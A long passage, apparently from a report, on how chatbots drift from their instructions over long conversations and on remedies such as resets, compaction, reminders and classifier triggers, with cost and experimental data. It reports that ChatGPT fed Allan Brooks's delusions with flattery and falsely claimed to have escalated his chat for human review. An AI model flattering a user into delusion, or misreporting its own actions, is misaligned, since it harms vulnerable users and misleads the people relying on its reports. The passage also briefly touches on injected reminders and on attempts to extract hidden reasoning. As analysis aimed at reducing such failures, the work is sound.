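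Read literally, the ban would also seem to prevent OpenAI from using its safety summaries with minors in New York. Those summaries can carry signs of distress from one chat to the next, which is the sort of information the law restricts. California's rules on memory avoid this problem by exempting information needed for the child's safety. New York's attorney general can issue regulations, which may settle the question.

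Both new laws also restrict flattery of minors. If a chatbot becomes more flattering as a session gets longer, the operator has to change its replies, because a notice that it isn't human won't be enough to comply with that restriction.

### Allan Brooks and starting again

A few months before OpenAI introduced break notices, Allan Brooks spent nearly a month talking with ChatGPT about a formula he believed the world depended on. ChatGPT also led him to believe that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self were evidence that he could not die. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission. His *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) put their length at over one million words, more than the seven Harry Potter books combined.

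A million words in three to four weeks is roughly 36,000 to 48,000 words a day, which would take two and a half to three hours to read at 250 words a minute. Brooks also had to write his messages, so he probably spent longer, but a notice every three hours might still have appeared only once or twice a day. The chatbot was also telling him that the fate of the world was in his hands, which could have made a notice easier to ignore.

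By the end, ChatGPT probably wasn't reading everything it had told Brooks, because some of the earlier text had dropped out of its context window or was in other chats. A million words come to more than a million tokens, which would overflow even the window that Google advertises for Gemini. The delusion continued anyway. It could have been carried forward by recent messages, saved memories or Brooks himself, who had good reason to keep explaining his discoveries.

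So a new session might have helped Brooks if he had switched memory off and asked for an assessment of his formula, because the model would have had no record of its earlier praise to build on. But if he had introduced himself as the man who discovered the formula, it could have started agreeing with him again. A cap of five or even 30 turns would have forced many restarts during the month, which would have been a nuisance but would have given ChatGPT many chances to respond differently.

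When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the matter internally, and a few hours later it told him that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation.

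This matters for any measure that relies on the user to notice a problem and ask the chatbot for help. Adler recommends giving the model an up-to-date list of the product's features and regularly testing whether it describes its abilities honestly. An operator that wants people to start a new chat when something goes wrong could add that advice to the list.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team. After an automated exchange, the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it had stored. The next reply was a general message about mistakes in chatbots' answers. Adler accepts that support staff receive an enormous number of messages and that many aren't equipped to deal with a crisis, but argues that a company should staff its support team to handle such reports.

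Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the transcripts. This suggests that a classifier would be a better trigger than elapsed time or the number of turns. The software could send a reminder, offer a new session or alert a person when the classifier detects a chatbot encouraging a delusion. It would not interrupt long but harmless conversations, such as those of a user who had spent three weeks editing a novel.

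### Conversations that Claude ends

In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 the ability to end a conversation in its consumer apps. Once a model ends a chat, the user can't send any more messages in it but can start another one immediately.

Anthropic developed the feature mainly as part of its work on model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral consideration. It was uncertain about the answer but considered the feature an inexpensive precaution. The feature was intended for extreme cases in which a user persists with abusive or harmful requests. Claude was to end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation had failed, or if the user explicitly asked it to. It was not to do so when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

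These conditions make the feature a poor remedy for drift. A polite user whose chatbot has started to flatter them would never trigger it. Claude reads the whole conversation before deciding whether to end it, so drift could affect that decision too. Someone in Brooks's position might well count as at risk, in which case Claude should keep talking.

After a chat ends, the user can still edit an earlier message and continue from there, which creates a new branch of the conversation. The model then reads only the messages up to that point. If a conversation went wrong in turn 30, a branch from turn 25 keeps the first 24 turns and leaves out the bad replies.

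A branch can therefore do more for adherence than the ending itself. It removes bad examples, as a reset does, while keeping much of the useful context. But the user has to branch from the right place. Someone who branches at turn 29 of a conversation that has grown steadily more flattering since turn 10 will keep most of the flattery. The new branch also lacks any useful work from later turns, unless the user copies it across.

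### Replacing the history with a summary

Compaction is meant to keep the useful part of a conversation without asking the user to choose it. When the text approaches a limit, the software has a model summarize the older messages, then sends the summary in their place. Some products may also keep the latest messages word for word.

When the software compacts a conversation, it can keep the system prompt unchanged at the top. If compaction reduces everything else in a 100,000-token conversation to 5,000 tokens, a 2,000-token system prompt goes from 2% of the text to 29%. This should help if newer text had been outweighing the instructions.

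Instructions the user gave during the conversation are more easily lost. A request in turn 3 for no bullet points survives only if the summary mentions it. The same is true of anything the operator inserted into a user's message. A poor summary might omit an operator's reminder or attribute it to the user.

A summary can also remove bad replies but keep the mistake behind them. If ChatGPT had summarised Brooks's conversation as "the user has discovered a formula of global importance", the next reply would have started from that claim without any of the discussion that might have shown it was wrong. In the research MIT News described, condensed user profiles produced the largest increases in agreeableness, which is some evidence for this worry.

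Summaries may also be inaccurate. OpenAI's safety summaries are short and cover a narrow subject, yet in more than 4,000 evaluations they scored 4.34 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 4.93 for relevance. A summary of an entire conversation contains many more details that could be wrong.

*The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) is one user's report of what this can look like in practice. Some of it rests on what Claude told the user about its own tools, and the rest comes from a data export that the user downloaded from Claude's website.

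EshAlora had been playing out a thriller with Claude since 5 August 2026, in a chat that grew to more than six thousand messages, or over three thousand turns. The app compacted it at least six times. After each of the first four compactions, Claude received a summary but not the latest messages, along with a note that it could use its tools to open a transcript file of the full conversation. The model may still recover a detail missing from the summary, but it first has to detect that it needs to look it up.

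After the fifth compaction, on 29 September, Claude Opus 5.5 could no longer look up earlier events. It continued the current scene but had lost track of what happened a few scenes earlier, and it guessed wrong about one event. The transcript file now began at the compaction, and when Claude tried to read the older messages directly, it reported that a safety classifier had flagged the chat and hidden its content. EshAlora had to retell the important events.

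The app had never warned EshAlora that this could happen. Its safety filter had stopped six replies between 21 and 24 September, but the first pop-up referred only to a single message. EshAlora suspects that the first stop led to the flag. That stop came after a question about why Claude was showing its reasoning and had stopped using "anchors", which the filter seems to have classified as an attempt to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. If so, a false alarm made the history of a two-month conversation unavailable to the model.

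The missing transcript may have a different cause. Anthropic had recently merged its chat app with another product, Cowork, which could have changed how the app stores transcripts. An unflagged chat in the same project kept its full transcript after a compaction on 28 September. But as EshAlora recognises, one comparison isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

EshAlora's anchors were short rules that Claude was supposed to read before every turn, in effect a handmade reminder. By 21 September, after three compactions, Claude had stopped using them, perhaps because the summaries didn't pass the procedure on. A reminder that the model has to consult on its own can be lost to drift. Software that inserts the text automatically avoids this problem.

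Losing a few scenes from a story is serious because later events depend on them. In other conversations the loss might hardly matter, and a user who has finished correcting one document and moved on to another may be better off without the details of the first. An operator can reduce the risk of losing needed details by letting the user review and correct the summary before the conversation continues.

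### How the measures compare

The table covers conversations in which the operator keeps the system prompt in place throughout. Saved memories can bring some of the old conversation into a new one, so a reset may remove less than the table shows.

| Measure | What the model still sees | What the user loses | Could adherence recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on turns with a forced reset | The system prompt and new messages | The thread of the conversation, even if nothing was wrong | Yes, but drift can begin again |
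| New session started by the user | The system prompt and new messages | The earlier context, unless the user supplies it again | Yes, if the user doesn't bring the problem along |
| Daily or hourly time limit | The whole conversation, if the user returns to it | Time with the chatbot | Not unless the user starts a new chat |
| Reminder | The whole conversation and the inserted instructions | Possibly a consistent tone | Possibly, but the bad examples remain |
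| Break notice | The whole conversation | One click, or a moment's attention | Not unless the user starts a new chat |
| Chat ended by Claude | Nothing more, since the chat is closed | The chance to continue from the last message | Only in a new chat or a branch |
| Branch from an earlier message | Everything before the edited message, and the new version of it | Later work, unless the user copies it | Yes, if the branch starts before the drift |
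| Compaction | The system prompt, a summary and perhaps recent messages | Details and exact wording | Partly, if the summary leaves out the mistakes and keeps the instructions |

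## Deciding when a reminder appears and what it costs

An operator can have the software insert a reminder when the conversation reaches a certain length, when a classifier detects a problem, or when the topic changes. The choice affects how many harmless conversations the reminder interrupts. It also affects what the reminder can usefully include, because a turn count doesn't show what has gone wrong.

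### A fixed length

Length is the simplest trigger, because the software only has to count messages. Vectara's *Reminders*, the documentation for a platform on which companies build AI agents, describes two settings for it. One skips user messages at the start of a session, and the other sets how often the reminder appears after that. Vectara suggests skipping four to eight messages, then sending the reminder every three to five messages. If the operator skips six messages and then sends the reminder every four, it appears in turns 7, 11, 15 and so on, or 11 times in 50 turns. Vectara presents these numbers as a starting point and gives no measurements to support them.

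The operator also has to choose between counting tokens, which measures how much text is competing with the instructions, and counting turns, which measures how many of its own earlier replies the model could copy.

A length trigger misses everything that goes wrong before the threshold, such as Bing's confusion over the date in turn 2 of the Avatar conversation. It also interrupts everyone who talks for long enough, whether or not anything is wrong. Counting costs almost nothing, but the operator pays for every reminder it triggers.

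### A classifier

A classifier can avoid adding reminders to most long conversations, but it has to read enough of each one to recognise a problem that builds up gradually, and reading more text costs more. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model suited to classification, at $0.10 per million tokens for inputs of up to 100,000 tokens and $0.50 for longer ones. Checking a 50,000-token conversation once would cost half a cent, and checking a 120,000-token one would cost six cents.

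Classifiers also make mistakes, and when the problem is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages, or one in 10,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a classifier found all of these and wrongly flagged 1% of other messages, about 100 of every 101 alarms would be false. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because a classifier strict enough to avoid them would miss too many real cases.

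False alarms can be hard to identify. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies in such conversations were acceptable, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. An operator who measures a classifier against human judgments has to allow for that disagreement.

Some rules are easy enough to check without a classifier. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent whose software detects eight events, including five file reads in a row and the model declaring a job finished while its to-do list still has open items. A chatbot's software could check for emojis, bullet points or replies over a word limit in much the same way, but flattery would be harder to detect.

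Waiting for a problem also means that the reminder arrives too late to prevent it. This may be partly why Leins and colleagues found that waiting for measured drift had no overall advantage over a fixed schedule. Pydantic's *System Reminders*, the documentation for a set of agent-building tools, describes a second model that checks whether the first is still on track and adds a reminder only if it isn't. The check normally runs at the same time as the main model, which avoids a delay but means a correction may come too late for the reply that needed it.

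### A worked example of false alarms

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000,000 conversations, 20,000 pass the length threshold, and 200 of those need correction. A length trigger sends a reminder to all 20,000. A classifier that runs only on these long conversations flags 90% of the 200 that need correction and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The table also shows what happens if problems are ten times as common.

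| Long conversations that need correction | Trigger | Real cases reached | Real cases missed | Harmless conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Length | 200 | 0 | 19,800 |
| 200 | Classifier | 180 | 20 | 990 |
| 2,000 | Length | 2,000 | 0 | 18,000 |
| 2,000 | Classifier | 1,800 | 200 | 900 |

With 200 real cases, the classifier interrupts 95% fewer harmless conversations than the length trigger, but only 15% of the conversations it flags need correction. With 2,000 real cases, that share rises to 67% at the same accuracy, but the classifier misses 200 of them instead of 20. An operator therefore needs an estimate of how common the problem is before deciding whether a classifier is good enough.

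The operator also has to weigh false alarms against missed users. Accepting 19,800 false alarms to reach the last 20 people may be reasonable if a false alarm only stops the chatbot from opening with a compliment, but it probably isn't if the reminder makes the chatbot question a healthy user's grip on reality.

Both triggers miss trouble in the 980,000 shorter conversations. Running the classifier on those too would catch some of it, but at the same error rate it would wrongly flag about 49,000 more conversations, over twice as many as the length trigger interrupts. Most conversations are short (90% of Bing's had fewer than 15 messages), so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

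The 5% in the example is the chance of a false alarm over a whole conversation. If the classifier checked every message and had a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would flag 92% of harmless 50-turn conversations at least once, assuming independent errors. To keep the chance for the whole conversation at 5%, it could wrongly flag only about one message in 1,000.

Anthropic has published a comparable figure for other classifiers, which guard Claude Fable 5 against misuse in areas such as hacking. These classifiers take effect in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. That figure includes correct alarms, so the false alarm rate must be lower.

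### A change of topic

When a user changes the subject, the model no longer needs most of the earlier conversation. Parakhin said in 2023 that Bing could detect such changes, but only by making an extra model call, which would slow the service down.

Detection is also less reliable than it sounds. In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on conversations made by joining the openings of unrelated chats. For each user message, the model had to decide whether the topic had changed and list the earlier turns that were still relevant. They scored detection by F1, which is 1 if a model reports every real change and no false ones.

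When tested on detecting a change of subject, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.97 on factual questions and answers but 0.76 on casual chat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.94 and 0.70. A phrase announcing the change raised o3's score on casual chat to 0.86, but people often change the subject without announcing it. Most models also did worse when the change came later in the conversation, when an operator would most want to detect it. These models were old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

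Models that detected a new topic didn't always drop the old one. GPT-4o mini scored highest of the ten models, 0.81, at detecting unannounced topic changes in casual chat, but it listed earlier turns as relevant at every one of those changes.

A reminder triggered by a change of topic misses drift within a single subject. Bing's quarrel was about one film throughout, and Allan Brooks kept returning to his formula for weeks. It might also needlessly interrupt someone who moves from flights to hotels while planning a trip. A change of topic means the earlier text may no longer be needed, not that the model has stopped following its instructions, so it is a better time to offer a new session than to send a reminder.

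### What repeated copies cost

Suppose the software adds an 800-token reminder, about the length of the text users extracted from Claude, to each of 50 successive messages and keeps every copy. The reminders would total 40,000 tokens, while the rest of the conversation, at 500 tokens per turn, would total 25,000.

The model processes far more than 40,000 tokens of reminders because the software resends the whole conversation on every turn. It processes one copy of the reminder in the first turn, two in the second and 50 in the last. Without caching, the total is 800 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 1,020,000 tokens. If the software includes each copy for only one turn, the total is 40,000.

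Prompt caching makes the repeated reading cheaper. Before a model writes its reply, it converts the text it has received into an internal working state. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) explains that this conversion is the expensive part of handling input. Caching saves this state so that the next request can reuse it. Without caching, the system would have to reprocess the full history on every turn, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*.

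The model can reuse the saved state only up to the first difference between the old text and the new. A conversation normally grows at the end, so everything before the latest exchange still matches. By default, Anthropic's cache expires after five minutes without use, so it will be gone if someone takes ten minutes to reply. Developers can extend this to an hour at a higher price.

Ordinary input to Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens. Processing text and saving it to the cache costs $5 per million, and reusing the cached text costs $0.20 per million. The table applies these prices to the reminder, assuming the user always replies before the cache expires.

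| How the software sends the reminder | Reminder tokens processed over 50 turns | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| With every message, keeping all copies | 1,020,000 | $4.08 | $0.40 |
| With every tenth message, keeping all copies | 84,000 | $0.34 | $0.04 |
| With every message, showing each copy once | 40,000 | $0.16 | $0.16 |

Caching removes most of the expense of keeping every copy of the reminder, but the model still has 40,000 tokens of reminders in its context. These draw its attention away from the rest of the context.

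These costs also affect the choice of trigger. In the invented example, sending 50 reminders to each of the 20,000 long conversations would cost $3,200 if each copy were shown once. Sending them only to the 1,170 conversations the classifier flags would cost about $190. If Haiku 5.5 read each long conversation five times, at an average of 50,000 tokens, the checks would add $500. The classifier would therefore save money as well as reduce false alarms.

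### Why editing the system prompt is expensive

An operator could change the system prompt partway through a conversation instead of using reminders. But the system prompt comes before the first message, so adding even one sentence to it means that nothing after that sentence matches the cache.

In a 100,000-token conversation with Opus 5.5, reusing the cached text costs two cents. If the system prompt is edited, the model has to process and cache all of the text again, which costs about 50 cents. Adding an 800-token instruction at the end instead adds less than half a cent to the usual two. Editing the prompt also puts the new instruction as far as possible from the newest message.

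### System messages partway through a conversation

On 28 May 2026, Anthropic gave developers a way to add instructions later in a conversation without changing the system prompt. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the feature began with Claude Opus 4.8. A developer's software places a system message after the user's message, and the model follows it from then on. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains that a system message has the operator's authority and takes precedence over the original system prompt and any conflicting user requests.

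Sending reminders as system messages largely solves the problem of imitation reminders, because a user can't send a system message unless the developer's software allows it. The developer still has to keep web pages and other outside text out of system messages, because Claude would treat that text as the operator's instructions.

An ordinary system message stays in the conversation, so repeated reminders would accumulate. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic introduced a test version of system messages that apply to only one turn. Once the next user message arrives, the model no longer receives the old reminder, which then stops using tokens. But the developer's software must keep sending the old message unchanged, because deleting it would alter the earlier text and invalidate the cache.

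The replies that the model wrote under the reminder do stay in the conversation, so a change of tone can still outlast it.

None of this shows how the Claude app delivers its long-conversation reminder. As late as November 2026, one of the system prompts Anthropic publishes for the app described a reminder placed inside the user's message. Anthropic may also use one-turn messages in the app, but it hasn't confirmed this.

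It is also unclear whether a system message works better than text in the user's message. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* reports that OpenDev's developers tried both and found noticeably higher compliance when reminders looked like user messages. They suspect that after 40 turns the model treats another system message as background. The paper gives no figures for this comparison and came out two months before Anthropic's feature, so the result may not apply to Claude. The safest course is to test both with the model in question.

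### Short reminders and long ones

Vectara advises operators to keep reminders short. It considers a 30-token reminder useful, but calls a 300-token one "an instruction in disguise" that probably belongs in the system prompt. By that standard, the text extracted from Claude is far too long. But moving a long instruction back to the system prompt puts it where the model was already failing to follow it. It is better to keep the full rule in the system prompt and remind the model only of the part it is likely to stop following.

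To repeat only the rule at risk, the software has to identify it. If it finds an emoji in a reply, for example, it can repeat just the rule about emojis. A trigger based on conversation length doesn't identify a rule, so the operator has to repeat many rules or guess which one the model will break. That may be why Anthropic's reminder covers so many subjects.

OpenDev's developers also found that specific reminders worked better. Their first version told the model to try again after any error. They then sorted errors into six types and wrote advice for each, such as reading a file again before editing it. The model recovered substantially more often with this advice. They also had to limit how often each reminder could appear, because some had appeared at every step and the agent got stuck responding to them.

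Newer models may need less repetition. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt from its coding tool, Claude Code, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, and their scores on coding tests didn't measurably fall. Earlier models sometimes needed to see an instruction twice, or followed it better at the end of the context. The coding tests don't show whether Claude stays candid through 50 turns of flattery.

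Repeating an instruction can do harm if the copies disagree. Anthropic found requests that contained both an instruction to leave documentation as appropriate and another not to add comments. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but it had to think harder. In a customer-service test described by Martin, two contradictory rules about refunds led Opus 5.5 to withhold four refunds it should have paid.

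A reminder can easily create such a conflict when an operator revises the system prompt and forgets to update the reminder. If the reminder is a system message, Claude gives precedence to the later text and follows the outdated rule. Generating both texts from the same source would prevent this.

Strong wording is risky too. Martin reports that telling a model to be "maximally thorough" led to dozens of unnecessary searches. A reminder to be critical, written in capital letters, might similarly make a model criticize a user's poem too much. Anthropic recommends that system messages state facts instead of giving orders that seem to work against the user, because it trains Claude to resist such orders. A reminder that the user asked for short answers in turn 3 is therefore likely to work better than an order to ignore the user's latest request for more detail.

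## Testing whether repeated instructions restore adherence

If a chatbot stops flattering a user just after a reminder appears, the reminder may have caused the change, or the chatbot might have changed anyway. To find out, an operator needs to compare the chatbot's reply with what it would have written without the reminder. Several experiments on repeated instructions allow that comparison, and most of them found that repetition slows drift. There is much less evidence that repetition restores adherence after a model has drifted, and the most detailed results suggest that it does so only slightly and briefly.

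### What a sound test needs

The cleanest way to test a reminder is to compare the model's next reply with and without it, starting from the same conversation. Suppose a model has begun using bullet points despite instructions not to, and the software is about to send a reminder in turn 30. Researchers make two copies of the conversation, add the reminder to one, and have the model write the next reply in each. Because a model's replies vary from run to run, they repeat this with many conversations.

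The copy without the reminder is essential if a bad reply triggers the reminder, because the reply after an unusually bad one is often better whatever the operator does. An operator who compared only turns 29 and 30 would credit the reminder with all of that improvement.

Researchers also need to measure adherence at the start, just before the reminder and just after it. In a hypothetical example, a model follows an instruction in 90% of its first replies but in only 50% of its replies at turn 29. At turn 30, it follows the instruction 70% of the time with the reminder and 45% without it. The reminder restored 20 of the 40 percentage points lost and prevented a further loss of 5, so its total effect is 25 points.

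To test prevention instead, the operator repeats the instruction from the first turn onward and compares the result with conversations in which the model received it only once. Success in this test doesn't show that a reminder can restore adherence, because a model that has been reminded all along has few bad replies of its own to copy.

To see whether an improvement lasts, researchers have to continue both copies of the conversation, with and without the reminder, for several more turns. A simulated user can do this. Real users would know about the test if they had to continue both copies, so the operator has to send reminders in a random half of their conversations and compare average adherence between the two halves.

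The test should measure helpfulness separately from adherence, since a model can obey a ban on bullet points by refusing to answer. It should also measure tone separately. People who don't know where the reminder appeared could read each conversation and mark any place where the chatbot's manner seems to change. The test should include conversations in which adherence never fell, because an unnecessary reminder can do harm.

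### Two chatbots talking to each other

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, an early open-weight model, talk to each other. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French or to be joyful. To test a chatbot at a given turn, the researchers made a side copy of the conversation and replaced the latest message with a test question, so the test didn't affect later turns. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, for instance by estimating the probability that it was in French.

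Across 200 conversations, the tested chatbot's adherence to its own instructions fell significantly within eight turns. It also gradually adopted the other chatbot's instructions, which it could only have picked up from the conversation. This is some evidence for the imitation that Microsoft suspected in Bing.

Li and colleagues thought falling attention to the system prompt might cause the drift. In one set of attention weights in a smaller Llama model, the prompt's share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If the model had weighted all tokens equally, the share would have fallen smoothly, so the number of user messages may matter as well as the amount of text. The researchers acknowledged that finding drift and falling attention together doesn't prove that one causes the other.

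They then compared three remedies. The first repeated the system prompt before some or all user messages. The second ran the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerated the difference between the two results. The third, split-softmax, changed the attention weights directly. If π is the share of attention on the system prompt, split-softmax raises it to πᵏ, where k is a setting between 0 and 1, and reduces the other weights so that the total is still 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% rises to 20%.

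The more strongly the researchers applied any of the three remedies, the worse the model did on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For a given drop in MMLU score, split-softmax kept adherence at least as high as repetition did. When the researchers compared the two turn by turn at a similar drop, split-softmax worked better early in the conversation and repetition worked better later. Most companies that rent a model can't change its attention weights, so repetition may be the only one of the three they can use.

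This part of the study used only five system prompts, in 20 pairings. The repetition also ran throughout the conversation, so it tested prevention.

### A model in which drift levels off

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) proposed that drift settles at a stable level, which reminders can lower. They measured drift by comparing a model's predictions with those of GPT-4.1, their reference for on-task behaviour.

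Let t be the number of the turn and y a possible next token. Given the conversation so far, the tested model assigns y the probability qₜ(y), and GPT-4.1 assigns it pₜ(y). The drift at turn t is

Dₜ = Σ qₜ(y) × log(qₜ(y) / pₜ(y)),

where the sum covers all possible tokens. This quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero when both models make identical predictions. If the only possible answers were "yes" and "no", and the tested model gave them 80% and 20% while GPT-4.1 gave each 50%, the divergence would be about 0.19.

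The drift then changes from one turn to the next according to

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + gₜ(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ.

- gₜ(Dₜ) is the systematic change, which depends on how large the drift already is.
- ηₜ is random variation, which never exceeds a limit ε in either direction.
- δₜ is the reduction caused by a reminder, and is zero when there isn't one.

The equilibrium, D*, is the level of drift at which the average change is zero: E[Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ | Dₜ = D*] = 0, where E is the average over the random variation. Drift tends to fall when it is above D* and rise when it is below.

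Dongre and colleagues also give a limit on how far drift can be from its equilibrium:

|Dₜ − D*| ≤ λᵗ|D₀ − D*| + (ε − δ̄) / (1 − λ).

D₀ is the initial drift, δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the initial difference fades. Without reminders, drift ends up within a fixed band around D*. But the formula can't be right for reminders strong enough that δ̄ is larger than ε, because the right-hand side eventually becomes negative, and a distance can't be negative. It makes more sense to treat a reminder as lowering D*, which is how the researchers describe its effect in words.

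The paper estimates the equilibrium, D*, by fitting a straight line, a + bDₜ, to the change from each turn to the next and finding where it crosses zero, at −a/b. For LLaMA 3.1 8B without reminders, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which puts the equilibrium at 20.4. With reminders, it was 17.6. The estimate for GPT-4.1 also fell with reminders, from 1.8 to 0.6, but the estimate for LLaMA 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7, although the paper describes a consistent downward shift.

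The researchers interpret the negative values of b as a force pulling drift back to equilibrium, but b would also be about −1 if drift at each turn varied randomly around a fixed average, because a high value would usually be followed by a lower one. Without reminders, b was −0.96 for GPT-4.1 and −1.05 for the 70B model, so random variation alone could explain both results. With reminders, b was −2.44 for the 8B model. In the fitted equation, any value below −2 makes the swings around the equilibrium grow from turn to turn instead of shrinking.

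The simpler finding is more convincing. Over the turns they tested, divergence from GPT-4.1 moved up and down without growing steadily.

### What the goal reminders changed

In the main experiment, the tested models played the customer, not the assistant. Each had a goal, such as exchanging a keyboard or booking a flight, and talked to a customer-service agent. The researchers restated the goal in turns 4 and 7. OpenAI's o1 rated each message from 1 to 5 on how well it fitted the customer's goal, character and situation. The table gives averages over all turns.

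| Model playing the customer | Divergence without → with reminders | Change | Rating without → with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 5.83 → 5.39 | −7% | 2.84 → 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 → 6.38 | −6% | 2.86 → 3.38 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 6.88 → 6.07 | −12% | 2.69 → 3.42 |

The averages include the turns before the first reminder, so they probably understate its immediate effect. Divergence usually dropped right after a reminder but sometimes rose again later.

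The paper also contains a second set of numbers that doesn't match the first. In this set, the 8B model's divergence falls from 0.42 to 0.29 and its rating rises from 4.1 to 4.6. The paper's claim that reminders reduced divergence by up to 30% fits the second set. Both sets show that every model improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

In a separate task, models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points within a word limit, while the user asked for a more conversational style and a personal anecdote. In the paper's example, the limit was 130 words. LLaMA 3.1 8B wrote 118 words, then 170 and 160, and then 125 after a reminder in turn 4. The reminder restored adherence to the limit after the model had broken it, but the example ends with that reply, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasted.

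### Correcting a student who stops acting like one

The experiment by Leins and colleagues comes closest to testing whether repeated instructions restore adherence. Four recent models each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, and another model played the friend, asking short, sympathetic questions. Each of the 1,200 conversations lasted 14 turns.

After every two turns, four models that had not seen the persona rated the student's latest messages on an 18-item ADHD questionnaire, scored from 0 to 54. A falling score meant that the model playing the student was portraying its assigned symptoms less strongly.

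The researchers compared three kinds of correction. The first repeated the whole persona. The second was a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona in the system prompt. For the third, a separate model read the questionnaire results and wrote two to four sentences about the symptoms that had become too weak or too strong. Each correction went into a user message marked as coming from the system, and the software removed it after one reply.

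On the fixed schedule, the model received a correction after the second, fourth and sixth ratings. On the adaptive schedule, it received one after any rating from the second to the sixth that differed from the first by more than about four points.

| Correction | Schedule | First score | Last score | Share kept | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.5 | 7.6 | 28% | |
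| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 41% | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder | Adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | 40% | 27% |
| Whole persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 50% | 35% |
| Whole persona | Adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | 49% | 38% |
| Instruction about specific symptoms | Adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | 71% | 87% |

The last column compares the decline after the second rating with the decline in the uncorrected conversations. Repeating the whole persona worked somewhat better than referring back to it. For a student with moderate symptoms, the two-sentence reminder had no statistically significant effect. The adaptive schedule didn't reduce the number of interruptions. When repeating the whole persona, it typically sent four corrections, compared with three on the fixed schedule.

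The specific instructions did best by far, but the comparison favours them because the model that wrote them was given the student's scores on the same questionnaire the researchers used to judge success. Leins and colleagues also didn't test specific instructions on a fixed schedule. Even so, the result fits what OpenDev's developers found about specific reminders.

### How much of the loss came back

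The fixed schedule makes it possible to separate restoration from prevention. The model received a correction in three of the six intervals between the first and last ratings, and none in the other three. Leins and colleagues report the average change for each type of interval.

| | Whole persona | Two-sentence reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in an interval without a correction | −5.19 | −4.77 |
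| Average change in an interval with a correction | +0.82 | −0.55 |
| Total lost in the three intervals without one | 15.57 | 14.31 |
| Total regained in the three intervals with one | 2.46 | None (a further 1.65 lost) |
| Share of the loss recovered | 16% | 0% |

Repeating the whole persona recovered about a sixth of the adherence the model had lost. The two-sentence reminder recovered none on average, although it nearly stopped the decline while it was active.

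The reminders still helped. After the second rating, uncorrected conversations lost about 2.4 points per interval, so an interval in which the model received the whole persona ended about 3.2 points higher than it otherwise might have. Roughly three-quarters of that benefit came from preventing further loss, and the rest came from restoring adherence.

The benefit also faded quickly. If the score fell by roughly 8 points in the first interval, before any correction, as it did in the uncorrected conversations, it must have fallen by nearly 4 points in each of the other two intervals without a correction. That would more than cancel the 0.82 points the model had just regained.

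An extra experiment with five corrections instead of three supports the same conclusion. At the sixth rating, the conversations that repeated the persona more often scored 4.59 points higher, but only they had just received a correction. At the seventh rating, when both groups had just received one, the scores were 13.55 and 13.22. An operator who measures adherence only in the reply after a reminder could therefore greatly overestimate the reminder's lasting effect.

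### Giving an instruction once or in every turn

*DIAL* (2026) mainly studies controlling a model by changing its internal state, but it also tests simply repeating an instruction. The researchers gave Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model, an instruction to work a concept into its replies, such as characters from superhero stories. Each conversation had ten turns, and two other models scored how clearly the concept appeared, from 0 to 2.

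When the instruction appeared only in the first user message, the score fell from 1.44 in turn 1 to 0.64 in turn 2 and 0.20 in turn 10, almost the same as the 0.16 scored without any instruction. Repeating the instruction in every user message preserved most of the original effect, with a score of 1.27 in turn 10.

The researchers also calculated an overall score that combined ratings for the concept, fluency, and how well the reply answered the request. In turn 10, this score was 1.34 with repetition and 0.25 without, so the model followed the repeated instruction without giving garbled or irrelevant replies.

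This is strong evidence that repeating an instruction prevents lapses, but the instruction was in a user message, not a system prompt. A person who asks for superheroes in one answer and then asks another question may not want superheroes again, so part of the sudden drop in turn 2 may have been a reasonable reading of the request. The test also doesn't show whether adherence would return if the instruction were first repeated in turn 10, after many replies without the concept.

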